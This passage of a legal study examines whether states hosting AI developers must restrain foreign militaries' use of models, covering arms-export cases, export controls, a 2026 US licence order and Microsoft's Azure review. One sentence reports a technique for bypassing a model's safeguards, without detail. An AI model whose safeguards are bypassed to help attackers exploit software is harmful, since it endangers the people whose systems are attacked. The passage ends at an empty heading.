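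Al-Haq also relied on customary law, including duties to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions and to prevent genocide. The Court of Appeal accepted the High Court's conclusion that there was no "widespread, representative and consistent practice" among states that have judged another state not to be committed to IHL. It added that, under the British constitution, the executive decides whether national security outweighs such a judgment. The conclusion about practice gives some support to the view that the external duty under Common Article 1 is not customary law. That support is limited because the judges were deciding what English law had absorbed from customary law, and they noted that courts should not normally cite a refusal of permission as authority.

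The High Court thought it reasonable for the government to believe that it could not persuade all its partners to stop supplying Israel, and that the programme's rules gave Britain no power to order this alone. It also held that the "grave risk to life" in Gaza did not come from the carve-out and would not disappear if Britain stopped its exports. That last point resembles the Dutch government's claim that the Americans would deliver the parts anyway. The ICJ rejected similar reasoning in 2007 as a defence to the duty to prevent genocide, but the High Court was considering the narrower question of whether the exports created a significant risk of helping people to commit crimes under two British statutes.

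The Netherlands and Britain have both joined the Arms Trade Treaty, but they reached opposite results on parts for the same aircraft, mainly because their domestic laws differ. Dutch law makes the treaty's criteria and the EU's binding on the minister, and the Dutch Supreme Court held that these criteria leave no room for other interests once there is a clear risk. British law allowed the minister to depart from a published policy for a good enough reason.

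The judges' restraint left the main international questions open. The Dutch Supreme Court did not decide whether there was a clear risk, and the British courts did not decide whether the carve-out complied with the treaty. Under Article 7, Britain could argue that the benefits to peace and security meant the risk was not "overriding". That argument would fail under Article 6(3) if officials knew that Israel would use the parts in attacks directed against civilians, but such knowledge requires more than awareness of a clear risk. A writer for Verfassungsblog (2025) agrees that a national court should ask only whether the minister could reasonably have reached the decision. This may be right for judges who share power with an elected government. An international court would have no such reason to defer, so a government's win in its own courts does not show that its exports were lawful under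 international law.

### One part or one model for many users

The organisations in both countries could sue because a minister had made a licensing decision about a military item. Under arms law alone, an ordinary general-purpose model requires no such decision. If Palestinian claimants wanted to challenge Microsoft's storage of Israeli defence ministry data in the Netherlands, for instance, they could not simply copy the F-35 case, because providing data storage is not an export of listed military goods. The comparison below is therefore most useful for models fine-tuned for military work, and for governments considering how they might license other models.

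| What is supplied | Does the supplier know the final user? | Can it exclude one user? | Can it act after delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts from the Dutch warehouse | Yes, for direct deliveries | Yes, by amending the licence | Only by refusing the next part |
| British parts for the shared pool | Not for each part | Not without its partners, according to the government | Only by withholding parts from the pool |
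| Hosted access sold by the developer | Usually, unless the customer hides its identity | Yes | Yes, by closing the account |
| Hosted access sold through another company's cloud | The cloud company usually does | Yes, if the cloud company cooperates | Yes, on the same condition |
| Open-weight release | No | No | No |

The British defence is weak for hosted access, because a provider can close one customer's account and leave the rest alone, as Microsoft did with some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions. A government could reasonably refuse to deny a model to one army if that meant switching it off for everybody, since hospitals and schools may depend on it too. But when the provider can cut off that army alone, a home state that had found a clear risk would have to explain why it could not at least require the provider to do so.

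Hosted access is also easier to trace than physical parts. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, found that the F-35 programme lacks accurate data on $31 billion of spare parts. Business AM's *Meer dan een miljoen onderdelen voor F-35-gevechtsvliegtuigen vermist* (2026) reports that the programme cannot track millions of parts in real time because its software is fragmented. A company that hosts a model can record which account sent each request. These records do not show what an officer did with the answer, and a unit might buy access through a front company, but they are much better evidence than an incomplete parts inventory.

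Sales through another company's cloud are closest to the British case. The Israeli military obtained OpenAI's models this way, through Microsoft. Both companies are American, so one government could regulate the whole chain. France has less control over Mistral's models, which Microsoft also offers to its customers. If a foreign army bought one through Microsoft, France would be in roughly Britain's position, having let a company supply a shared catalogue that another country's company manages. Mistral could still ask Microsoft for a contract clause excluding a particular army, and France could require it to ask, whereas Britain would have needed seven other governments to agree to a similar exclusion.

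Officials can also attach conditions to a licence. The Dutch appeal court indicated that, if Israel were at war with other states or armed groups in the region, the government could in principle license F-35 parts again with conditions on their use. An exchange of questions and answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025) shows that Dutch ministers have since excluded Israel from other general licences too, though exports such as parts for air defence remain possible. Limits on the tasks a hosted model may do would be somewhat easier to check than a condition on a spare part, because the part works the same way on every sortie. But the provider would have to examine what its military customer was doing, and many armies would not accept that for classified work.

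A defence company in another country may also build the model into its own product and sell that on. Under the EU's guidance on military goods that a buyer will incorporate and re-export, officials should consider how significant the goods are to the finished product and how easily they could be removed. Weights installed on the final customer's machines are easy to extract, because they can be copied while the original system keeps running.

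An air force that cannot get spare parts will eventually have to ground its aircraft, so refusing a delivery can still have an effect years after the first one. After an open-weight release, a state that reassessed the transfer would have no further deliveries to stop. A distilled model is even further outside the licensing system, because the home state never has an export of the finished model to license.

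## Export controls on models, and whether states see them as a legal duty

Arms transfer law leaves out most general-purpose models because its lists describe weapons and items made for them. Export control law also covers dual-use goods, and in June 2026 the US government used it to require a licence before any foreign national could use two of Anthropic's models. Restrictions like this could help create a customary duty for home states, but only if governments impose them because they believe international law requires them.

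### How the Wassenaar lists treat a model

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states, including the United States, Russia and nearly all EU members. China and Israel are not members. The group agrees on two common lists of items to control, one for munitions and one for dual-use goods. The lists have no legal force until a member puts them into its own law.

An exporter first has to decide whether a model is software or technology. Software means programs, and the Arrangement defines technology as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product", which includes blueprints, formulae and manuals. Weights fit neither category neatly. They do nothing until a program runs them, so they look like information, but with that program they are a working product. The definition's examples of technical data include "models", and SIPRI, a peace research institute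 in Stockholm, thinks that word could conceivably cover trained AI models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the same word has been in the American regulations since at least 1996, so it is very unlikely to have been written with AI models like Llama in mind.

Software needs a licence if an export control list describes it, or if it has been "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. A program trained to operate a listed naval sonar meets this test, but Llama does not meet it, just as it does not under the EU's military list. According to SIPRI, some states interpret the phrase more strictly than others.

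Technology needs a licence only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach the performance that put it on the list. For example, if the list covers sonars that detect objects beyond a certain range, model weights that let a sonar exceed that range may be "required". A general-purpose model that helped the engineers write their reports is not "required", even if it saved them months of work.

SIPRI suggests looking for signs of a model's intended use at each stage of its development. Basic learning algorithms have too many uses to be very informative, but the choice and labelling of training data can reveal a lot. A company that labels a million photographs of armoured vehicles probably has a military product in mind. The method works fairly well for purpose-built military models, since arms makers often commission their own data. It doesn't help much with GPT or Qwen, whose developers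 trained them on text about almost everything.

Even a model that met these tests could escape control, because the lists generally exempt software and technology in the public domain. The Arrangement defines this as software or technology made available without restrictions on its further dissemination. It is unclear whether Llama qualifies. Meta's terms ban military use but let people pass on the weights if they accept certain conditions. An official could treat those conditions as a restriction on dissemination, or could compare them to copyright, which the definition expressly disregards. If the second reading is right, the rules are weakest for open-weight releases, which no government can reverse.

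### Catch-all controls and the EU regulation

A catch-all control requires a licence for an item that isn't on a control list, because of who is buying it or what they want it for. SIPRI describes two standard triggers. One is use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the systems that deliver them, and the other is military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. Neither trigger would have applied to the Israeli military's purchase of OpenAI's models through Microsoft.

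The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation binds every member state. Its military catch-all, in Article 4, covers exports to countries under an EU arms embargo, such as Myanmar. But it defines "military end-use" narrowly, roughly as building an item into listed military equipment or using it to make, test or maintain such equipment. An exporter would need a licence to supply Myanmar's army with a French model for steering a missile, but Article 4 probably would not apply if the army wanted the model to translate intercepted calls, even though the transcripts might have more influence on whom the army attacks.

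Article 5 is more useful for protecting civilians. It lets a national authority require a licence for unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights and IHL. Exporters who learn from their own checks that a customer intends such a use must tell the authority. Few export laws name IHL as a reason to control civilian software. But the article covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance of people, and OpenAI designed Whisper to transcribe any speech. A European company that combined a transcription model with interception tools and sold the result to a foreign intelligence service would find it much harder to argue that Article 5 did not apply.

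SIPRI recommends that states extend their military end-use controls to high-risk buyers who might use AI models in grave violations of human rights and IHL. This would close much of the gap, but it is a proposal for new law, which suggests that present controls do not cover these buyers.

### The American control on weights

The United States first put model weights on its export control list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country. The entry did not cover published weights, so it would not have stopped the Chinese army's researchers from downloading Llama.

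The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, gave national security and foreign policy as its reasons for the rule. It cited an intelligence assessment that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, make it easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist human rights violations such as mass surveillance. It also cited its earlier finding that certain foreign militaries would use AI to improve "the speed and accuracy of their military decision making".

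The last reason shows how far the rule's purpose was from that of IHL. The bureau worried that rival armies would fight better. Greater accuracy might reduce the number of civilians those armies killed by mistake, whereas an ally's careless use of the same model could kill many civilians without threatening the United States. The mention of human rights violations is closer to IHL's concerns, but the bureau cited them as a danger to American interests, not as something international law obliged it to prevent.

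In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced it, but did not formally remove it until November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the repeal also deleted entry 4E091, so the American list no longer has an entry for model weights.

The November rule controls remote use of chips instead. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is the computing power of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, because it did not think they posed the same threat to national security. The licence requirement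 does not depend on whether a foreign army complies with IHL.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

The United States went much further in controlling hosted access. On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for everyone.

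The government had learnt of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and officials feared it would help attackers find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them too.

Lutnick used what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, by which the bureau tells one company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The government had used such letters before to restrict chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter relied on two provisions:

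- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018** allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations** allows the bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" user, or serve a military-intelligence use, in certain countries of concern.

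Section 744.22 applies unusually directly to foreign military use. It allows the home state to stop a company from supplying a foreign army's intelligence branch, even with an item that is on no control list. Such branches do work like translating intercepted calls. But the section covers only certain countries, which the US government chose mainly because it regards them as adversaries. They include China, Russia and Venezuela, but not Israel.

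The provision also fit the letter's restriction poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that Commerce used a rule about particular users in particular countries to restrict every foreign national. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models enabled. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the bureau a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide restriction on such grounds.

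On 26 June Lutnick exempted one of the models, Mythos 5, from the licence requirement for a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he referred to "diversion risks" and the safeguards against them. Fable 5 still needed a licence. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that he withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June. The restrictions had lasted 18 days.

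The head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He said such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The State Department usually speaks for the government on what the Geneva Conventions require of it, so the lack of a need for its approval makes it less likely that the order was based on a view about IHL.

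### Whether using a model is an export

Export law traditionally governs things that cross a border, and when a foreign user reaches a model through hosted access, only the model's answers cross it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers whether the controlled item could be the weights, the answers or access itself.

The weights are the easiest to classify as technology, but controlling them would affect only people who can obtain or work with them, such as Anthropic's foreign engineers. A model's answer might also count as technology if it contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item, for instance code for a cyberattack. Harvard Law Review argues, however, that Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled item that their answers would help to build.

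The US Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting a foreigner use cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Under its regulations, technology is "released" only when someone reveals it, and a person who asks Fable 5 a question never sees its weights or code.

The government's best answer may be distillation. If a customer can train a rival model on enough of the original model's answers, then access does transfer some of the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this with reverse engineering. Programmers can, with much work, reconstruct something like a program's source code from its object code, the form a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is good as a reading of the regulations, but it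 understates the practical problem. A foreign army that distils a model gets a system it can alter and run on its own machines, which is much the same result that a control on weights is meant to prevent.

No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note from Spencer Fane, which represented Legion.

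Congress had already begun to consider the gap. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, reports that the House voted 369 to 22 on 12 January for a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that existing law does not give the bureau this power. The inference is fair but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency arguably has. When two senators introduced their own version, the Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025) said only that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access. The bill would not necessarily cover Fable 5, since it concerns remote access to items already subject to export controls. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, IAPS, an AI policy institute, nevertheless expects that the bill could affect how the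 bureau interprets its powers over AI models.

Other proposals after the June order would not depend on the definition of an export. A House bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Either would make it easier for the US government to restrict hosted access. But a duty of care in American law would bind the companies, and would not show that the United States believed it owed a duty to other countries.

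The doubts about American export law matter less to a claimant than they seem to. If the Genocide Convention required the United States to stop a company from serving a particular army, Congress's failure to pass the Remote Access Security Act would not be a defence.

### China's controls

China has its own export rules that can cover AI. Its catalogue of restricted technologies requires a licence to export certain technology for speech recognition, speech synthesis and personalised recommendations. The government expanded the catalogue in August 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok. An army needs speech recognition, among other things, to process intercepted calls.

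China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers military and dual-use goods, technology and services. Under its catch-all provision, exporters also need a licence for an unlisted item if they know, should know or have been told by the government that it may endanger China's national security and interests, or be used for weapons of mass destruction or terrorism. Officials deciding on a licence must consider the end user, the end use and China's international obligations. The law does not mention international humanitarian law, but the reference to international obligations is broad enough to include the Geneva Conventions and the Arms Trade Treaty.

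China has also barred some exports to particular foreign militaries. In December 2024 the commerce ministry prohibited exports of dual-use items to American military users or for military purposes, and in January 2026 it announced a similar ban for Japan. It gave national security and non-proliferation as its reasons. Both bans concern controlled dual-use items, and Alibaba has kept publishing Qwen models that anyone can download, including American and Japanese military units.

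China and the United States both have laws that can stop a company from supplying a foreign military, and both have used them mainly against rivals.

### From practice to duty

A practice becomes customary law only if it is general among states and they follow it out of a sense of legal duty, known as opinio juris. In the 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf cases, the ICJ explained that frequency alone does not show this sense of duty, because states do many things almost invariably out of courtesy or convenience, such as observing diplomatic ceremony.

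There is little state practice on models. The one control-list entry written for the weights of general-purpose models never took effect in practice, and the one order restricting use of such models lasted 18 days. A supporter of a wider duty could count the much larger practice on dual-use exports in general, since nearly all industrial states require licences for some items and many restrict exports to military buyers. That practice is general enough, so the argument depends on why states follow it.

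The United States consistently gave national security and foreign policy as its reasons for the controls. Its choice of which countries to restrict also suggests that it was not acting from a legal duty to protect civilians. The controls depend mostly on which governments it distrusts, whereas such a duty would make them depend on how foreign armies behave. It also promotes AI exports to friendly governments without publishing any test of their compliance with IHL. American arms embargoes do cover Myanmar and Sudan, whose armed forces have committed atrocities, but this does not show that the United States thought it was legally bound to restrict them.

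A state can use the same export rule to protect its own security and to fulfil a duty to others, and officials who write these rules have little reason to list every legal ground. This explains why the rules might not mention a legal duty even if the state believes it has one. But someone who alleges a customary duty still has to produce evidence of that belief, such as a government citing its IHL obligations when it refuses a licence, or protesting to another state for failing to restrain a model company.

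The EU comes closest to supplying evidence that states see export controls as a legal duty (opinio juris). Article 5 of its dual-use regulation refers to serious violations of IHL, and the preamble connects export controls with member states' international commitments and responsibilities, including respect for IHL. A lawyer could fairly argue from this that 27 states do not regard export controls as purely a matter of policy. But "commitments and responsibilities" is a looser phrase than "obligations", the controls in Article 5 cover only surveillance products, and the EU is one region. When the United States and about two dozen other governments agreed in 2023 to consider human rights in export licensing, they expressly called their code of conduct voluntary and non-binding, which is evidence against opinio juris.

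Export controls might also help to interpret an existing treaty, even if they do not create a new customary rule. Under the law of treaties, the parties' later practice counts if it establishes that they agree on what the treaty means. One could argue that states restrict military exports because they understand the duty to "ensure respect" in Common Article 1 to require it. But Commerce did not cite the Geneva Conventions as a basis for restricting Fable 5, and nobody can infer an agreed reading of a treaty from an order about computer security.

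Export controls are much better evidence of what a home state can do than of what it believes the law requires, and a claimant has to prove both. In June 2026 a single letter from the US government led a company to withdraw two models worldwide on the same day, so the United States could hardly deny that it can restrict hosted access. A court that found a duty in another source, such as the Genocide Convention, could treat the order in that letter as proof that the government had the power to impose a narrower restriction on one army.

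### Declarations and resolutions on military AI

States have addressed IHL more directly in their statements on military AI. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, affirms that the use of AI in armed conflict must comply with states' obligations under IHL. The endorsing states agree to measures such as legal reviews, testing and training, but nearly all the measures concern their own military AI capabilities. None covers exports or companies that supply foreign forces.

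It also fits general-purpose models badly. Endorsing states should ensure that military AI has "explicit, well-defined uses" and that engineers have designed it for those uses. A general-purpose model has no defined use until an army gives it one. The user state could meet the standard by limiting the model to particular tasks, but the home state could not impose those limits on an army it does not command.

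A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed a set of principles, but the United States and China did not. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) criticises the declarations and summits for abstract language of "responsibility" that may obscure obligations states already have. The criticism is justified in the case of suppliers, because a government can endorse "responsible" military AI without taking any position on whether it must restrain a company that sells to a foreign military.

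The UN General Assembly adopted its second resolution on military AI in December 2025, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) lists the opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The ICJ accepts that Assembly resolutions can be evidence of opinio juris, depending on their content and how states voted. In 1996 it found that a series of resolutions against nuclear weapons did not establish opinio juris, partly because so many states had opposed them or abstained. The vote on military AI was far less divided, but the opponents included the United States, where GPT, Claude and Llama are developed, and Israel, the user state in the best-documented case of a foreign military using such models.

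The resolution's content weakens it as evidence of a legal duty more than the vote does. Its main practical decision was to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, and even a unanimous vote to hold talks would not have shown that states believed they had a duty to control exports. A separate resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, on which China abstained, called for further work on the elements of a possible agreement. Those weapons select and attack targets without human intervention, and armies did not use general-purpose models that way in the documented cases.

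The most relevant passage is in the UN secretary-general's 2025 report on military AI, which summarised submissions from 31 member states and others. According to Bruun and colleagues, the states' priorities for future talks included national regulation "to ensure private sector compliance with international law". Some governments evidently think private suppliers need attention. But calling such regulation a priority for talks is not the same as saying the law already requires it, and is at least as consistent with states having yet to agree on a rule.

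### Military exemptions in civilian AI laws

Laws on civilian AI could place duties on model companies, but they mostly exclude military use. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the United States and Israel have signed, excludes matters of national defence. Bruun and colleagues note that the UN's new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance also deal only with non-military uses.

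A sceptic can argue that these exclusions confirm that no duty exists. Legislators wrote detailed rules for AI companies and chose to leave armies out. If they had believed that international law required them to stop companies from contributing to foreign attacks, these rules would have been an obvious place to say so.

The preamble to the AI Act explains the military exclusion differently, justifying it partly by describing public international law as "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. The EU therefore excluded military systems on the understanding that other law governs them, so the exclusion does not show that it thought states were free to ignore the matter. But the preamble does not say whether international law imposes duties on a supplier's home state.

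The exclusion covers only AI that is exclusively military, so Mistral keeps its ordinary duties under the AI Act for a general-purpose model it sells to banks and hospitals, even if a foreign defence ministry also buys it. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act defines these by their significant impact on the EU market, so an unlawful air strike on another continent would be hard to include. A European regulator could ask Mistral how its model might endanger people in the EU, but would have much less basis in the Act for asking how a foreign army chooses its targets.

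## What a state can know and do about a released model

Even if one of these rules obliges a home state to act, the state would owe only reasonable care, so the content of its duty depends on what officials could have learnt, when, and what they could then have changed. An invented case makes it easier to compare the three routes with everything else held equal.

In January a company releases a model that transcribes, translates and summarises speech. In March an army fighting rebels in a border province starts using it on intercepted phone calls, mainly to find the houses where the rebels sleep. The army has linguists who could listen to the recordings, but its officers soon stop asking them and bomb houses based on the model's summaries alone. In June UN investigators report that 19 such strikes killed 71 civilians, and that they found no sign of fighters in any of the houses. They quote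 a deserter from the targeting unit, who describes how the checks stopped. In September the unit bombs another house in the same way and kills a family of six.

The army has probably breached its duty to take precautions. Whether the home state has breached its own duty depends on what it did before September. The home state can take five main measures, and few of them work on every route.

| Measure | Hosted access | Open-weight release | Distillation |
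|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment before release | Useful, and officials can repeat it for each new version | The last check before copies spread | Covers the teacher model only |
| Licence | For each military customer | For the release as a whole | For access to the teacher, if anyone recognises the customer |
| Customer checks | When the account opens and when it comes up for renewal | None, if anyone can download | When the account opens, perhaps in a front company's name |
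| Use reports | From the provider's account records | Only from outsiders | From signs of mass questioning |
| Suspension | At any time | No effect on existing copies | Ends further copying but leaves the student model running |

### What Microsoft could see

The home state can learn and do the most when the company hosts the model, provided that the company knows what its customer is doing. Microsoft's review of its own dealings with Israel's defence ministry is the best evidence on whether companies know this.

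After a first review, Microsoft (2025) said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza or that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms of service. The review drew on interviews with dozens of employees, a study of documents and an outside firm's fact-finding. Microsoft acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, and that it could not see the ministry's work on other companies' clouds.

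On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was keeping recordings of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. According to DutchNews.nl's *Israel used Microsoft’s Dutch data centre for mass surveillance* (2025), the files behind the Guardian's report suggested that 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, was stored in the Netherlands by July 2025. A smaller amount was stored in Ireland. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether all of this data belonged to Unit 8200. It also reports that intelligence sources described officers using the calls to prepare airstrikes and identify targets.

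Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the evidence supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. The company had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

The second review's investigators worked from financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. As in the first review, they did not open the ministry's data, but this time journalists had given Microsoft specific allegations to check. Smith thanked the Guardian and admitted that some of its sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

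The reversal was also narrow. Smith confirmed in his message that the ministry had used certain services, but did not say whether anybody had used them to harm people. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports that Covington's factual findings have not changed since. Microsoft has thus never confirmed that a stored call led to a strike, and it could hardly do so, because it does not read the calls.

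A government that questions a company's headquarters may also get an honest but incomplete answer. The Decoder relays a report by Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, that Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. The subsidiary's head left in May 2026, and several managers responsible for governance reportedly left too. Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that when Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry on 4 June 2026, its new measures included changes to how it oversees employees with security clearances from foreign governments. Such employees may know what a military customer is doing but be forbidden to tell their employer.

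### What the cut-off stopped

Microsoft disabled specific storage and AI services for one unit, but kept the ministry as a customer and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. In the 2026 summary, Microsoft still lists AI services, "including language translation", among those it provides to the ministry. Translation is the most important service in the accounts of targeting that Israeli officers gave the Associated Press, so the cut-off may have left part of the problem unaddressed. Microsoft does not explain in the summary which units still have access or for what.

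The unit also appears to have kept its recordings. A complaint described in The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* alleges that the ministry began moving surveillance files in bulk from European servers to Israel on 7 August, the day after the Guardian article and seven weeks before the cut-off. Microsoft confirms that the customer moved data in August and eventually stored it with another provider. Sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to use Amazon's cloud.

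For a suspension to work, a state would have to act faster and in a different sequence. It could first order the provider to preserve its account records and refuse any unusual increase in transfer limits, then announce an inquiry. Freezing the files would be much more aggressive, because they belong to a foreign army whose government would probably claim immunity for them. The provider's own records raise fewer difficulties, and the home state needs them to learn who used which service and how much.

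### The invented army as a hosted customer

In January the home state could know how well the model translates, but not who will buy it. In March the company learns that a defence ministry at war has opened an account. If the law requires providers to report sales to foreign armed forces engaged in a conflict, the government learns this too. A useful report would name the unit, the services and the expected volume. The requirement would be a small burden, since it would apply only to sales to armies at war, and most customers are not. At this stage officials may have no particular reason to expect unlawful attacks, so they could reasonably allow the sale on condition that a linguist listens to every recording used in deciding on a strike.

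By June the government has the UN report and can now ask the provider for the account records, which might show that the unit sends the model 30,000 hours of audio a month. A linguist listening six hours a day, 25 days a month, gets through 150 hours, so checking everything would take 200 linguists. The army only has to check the calls it acts on, so that figure alone proves little. But combined with the deserter's account, it gives the government a good reason to ask the army how many strikes it has checked and who checked them.

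If the army will not answer, the government can have the company suspend service to the targeting unit but not to the army's hospitals and payroll. The company would lose revenue and the two governments would quarrel. More seriously, an army that loses its translations may go on bombing with worse information, and a family might die as a result. That risk is a reason to demand the return of human checks first and to suspend the service only if the army refuses, but it does not justify doing nothing from June to September. If a duty exists, I think that omission would be unreasonable, because the warning was specific and the state could act against one account. After the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026, the United States in particular would struggle to argue that it could not have acted in time.

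### Dutch and Irish servers

If the company's servers are in another country, that state can also act, but it may know even less. On 12 August 2025 the Dutch MP Teunissen asked the economic affairs minister, Karremans, whether Microsoft's data centre at Middenmeer held the recordings. *Vragen van het lid Teunissen (PvdD) aan de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Teunissen and Karremans, 2025) records his reply of 23 September that he could not tell. Data centres do not have to report what type of data they store, the minister had no legal power to inspect it, and Microsoft had told him it could not confirm the allegation. Two days after the reply, Microsoft announced that it had found evidence of the ministry's storage in the Netherlands.

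The minister also pointed to the EU's Digital Services Act. Under that law, governments may not make hosting companies monitor everything they store, but a company that learns of illegal content must act promptly or risk liability. The Act fits this case poorly because, as the minister described it, it covers services offered to customers in the EU, and an Israeli military unit is not obviously such a customer. The country where a provider has its main EU establishment supervises compliance, so another country's regulator may be responsible for a Dutch data centre. The ban on general monitoring also would not prevent the Netherlands from giving an authority the power to investigate a specific allegation about a single building.

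The minister answered that under international law, complicity arises only when a state aids or assists another state's wrongful act, and that in the cabinet's view this had not happened. That is a fair answer under Article 16 if the Dutch state merely let a private data centre operate, but it does not answer a claim that the Netherlands failed to prevent something. Having no power to inspect would not be a defence to such a claim either.

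On 11 September, members of parliament Teunissen, Van Baarle and Dobbe (2025) proposed a stronger response. Their motion, *Motie van het lid Teunissen c.s*, asked the government to commission an independent inquiry and to suspend the planned expansion of the data centre until the inquiry was finished. They argued that the Netherlands risked complicity in genocide. The inquiry would have been a reasonable demand to make of a state with a duty. The suspension is harder to justify, because the centre serves many other customers and the recordings did not depend on the new buildings. Still, because data centres need land and local permits, a host state can apply a form of pressure that a distant home state cannot.

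If the complaint is right about the dates, the transfer began five days before Teunissen asked her question. A host state that waits for an allegation before it creates a power to investigate will probably be too late. In the invented case, the host state would need that power by June. It could then have the provider preserve its records while the home state dealt with the army.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission already has strong powers, although they exist for a different purpose. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaigning organisation, complained to the commission because Microsoft has its European headquarters in Ireland. It attached screenshots of Microsoft's internal systems from whistleblowers. According to The Irish Times, the ICCL alleges that Microsoft raised the ministry's storage quotas, which limit how much data a customer can move at once, and that the transfer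 would have been impossible without this. It also accuses Microsoft of opening its investigation only after the evidence had left Europe. Microsoft replied that customers own their data, that the transfer was the customer's choice, and that it "in no way impeded" the investigation. A spokesman for the commission said it was assessing the complaint.

The claim about quotas deserves the most attention because a company that only stores what a customer sends has a better excuse than one that helped the customer take it away after a public accusation. If the regulator finds an infringement, it can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $11 billion for Microsoft based on its most recent annual revenue. The Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL files Gaza complaint against Microsoft* also mentions an allegation that Azure hosts critical parts of Al Minasseq, a system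 the ICCL calls central to Israel's control of Palestinians' movement.

Data protection law could give investigators a legal reason to demand records, which the Dutch minister lacked. But because the law protects personal data, the regulator would ask whether Microsoft processed the recordings lawfully, not whether an air strike was lawful. The regulator would also have nothing to investigate if an army kept its files in its own country and ran a downloaded model on them there.

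### The same model as a download

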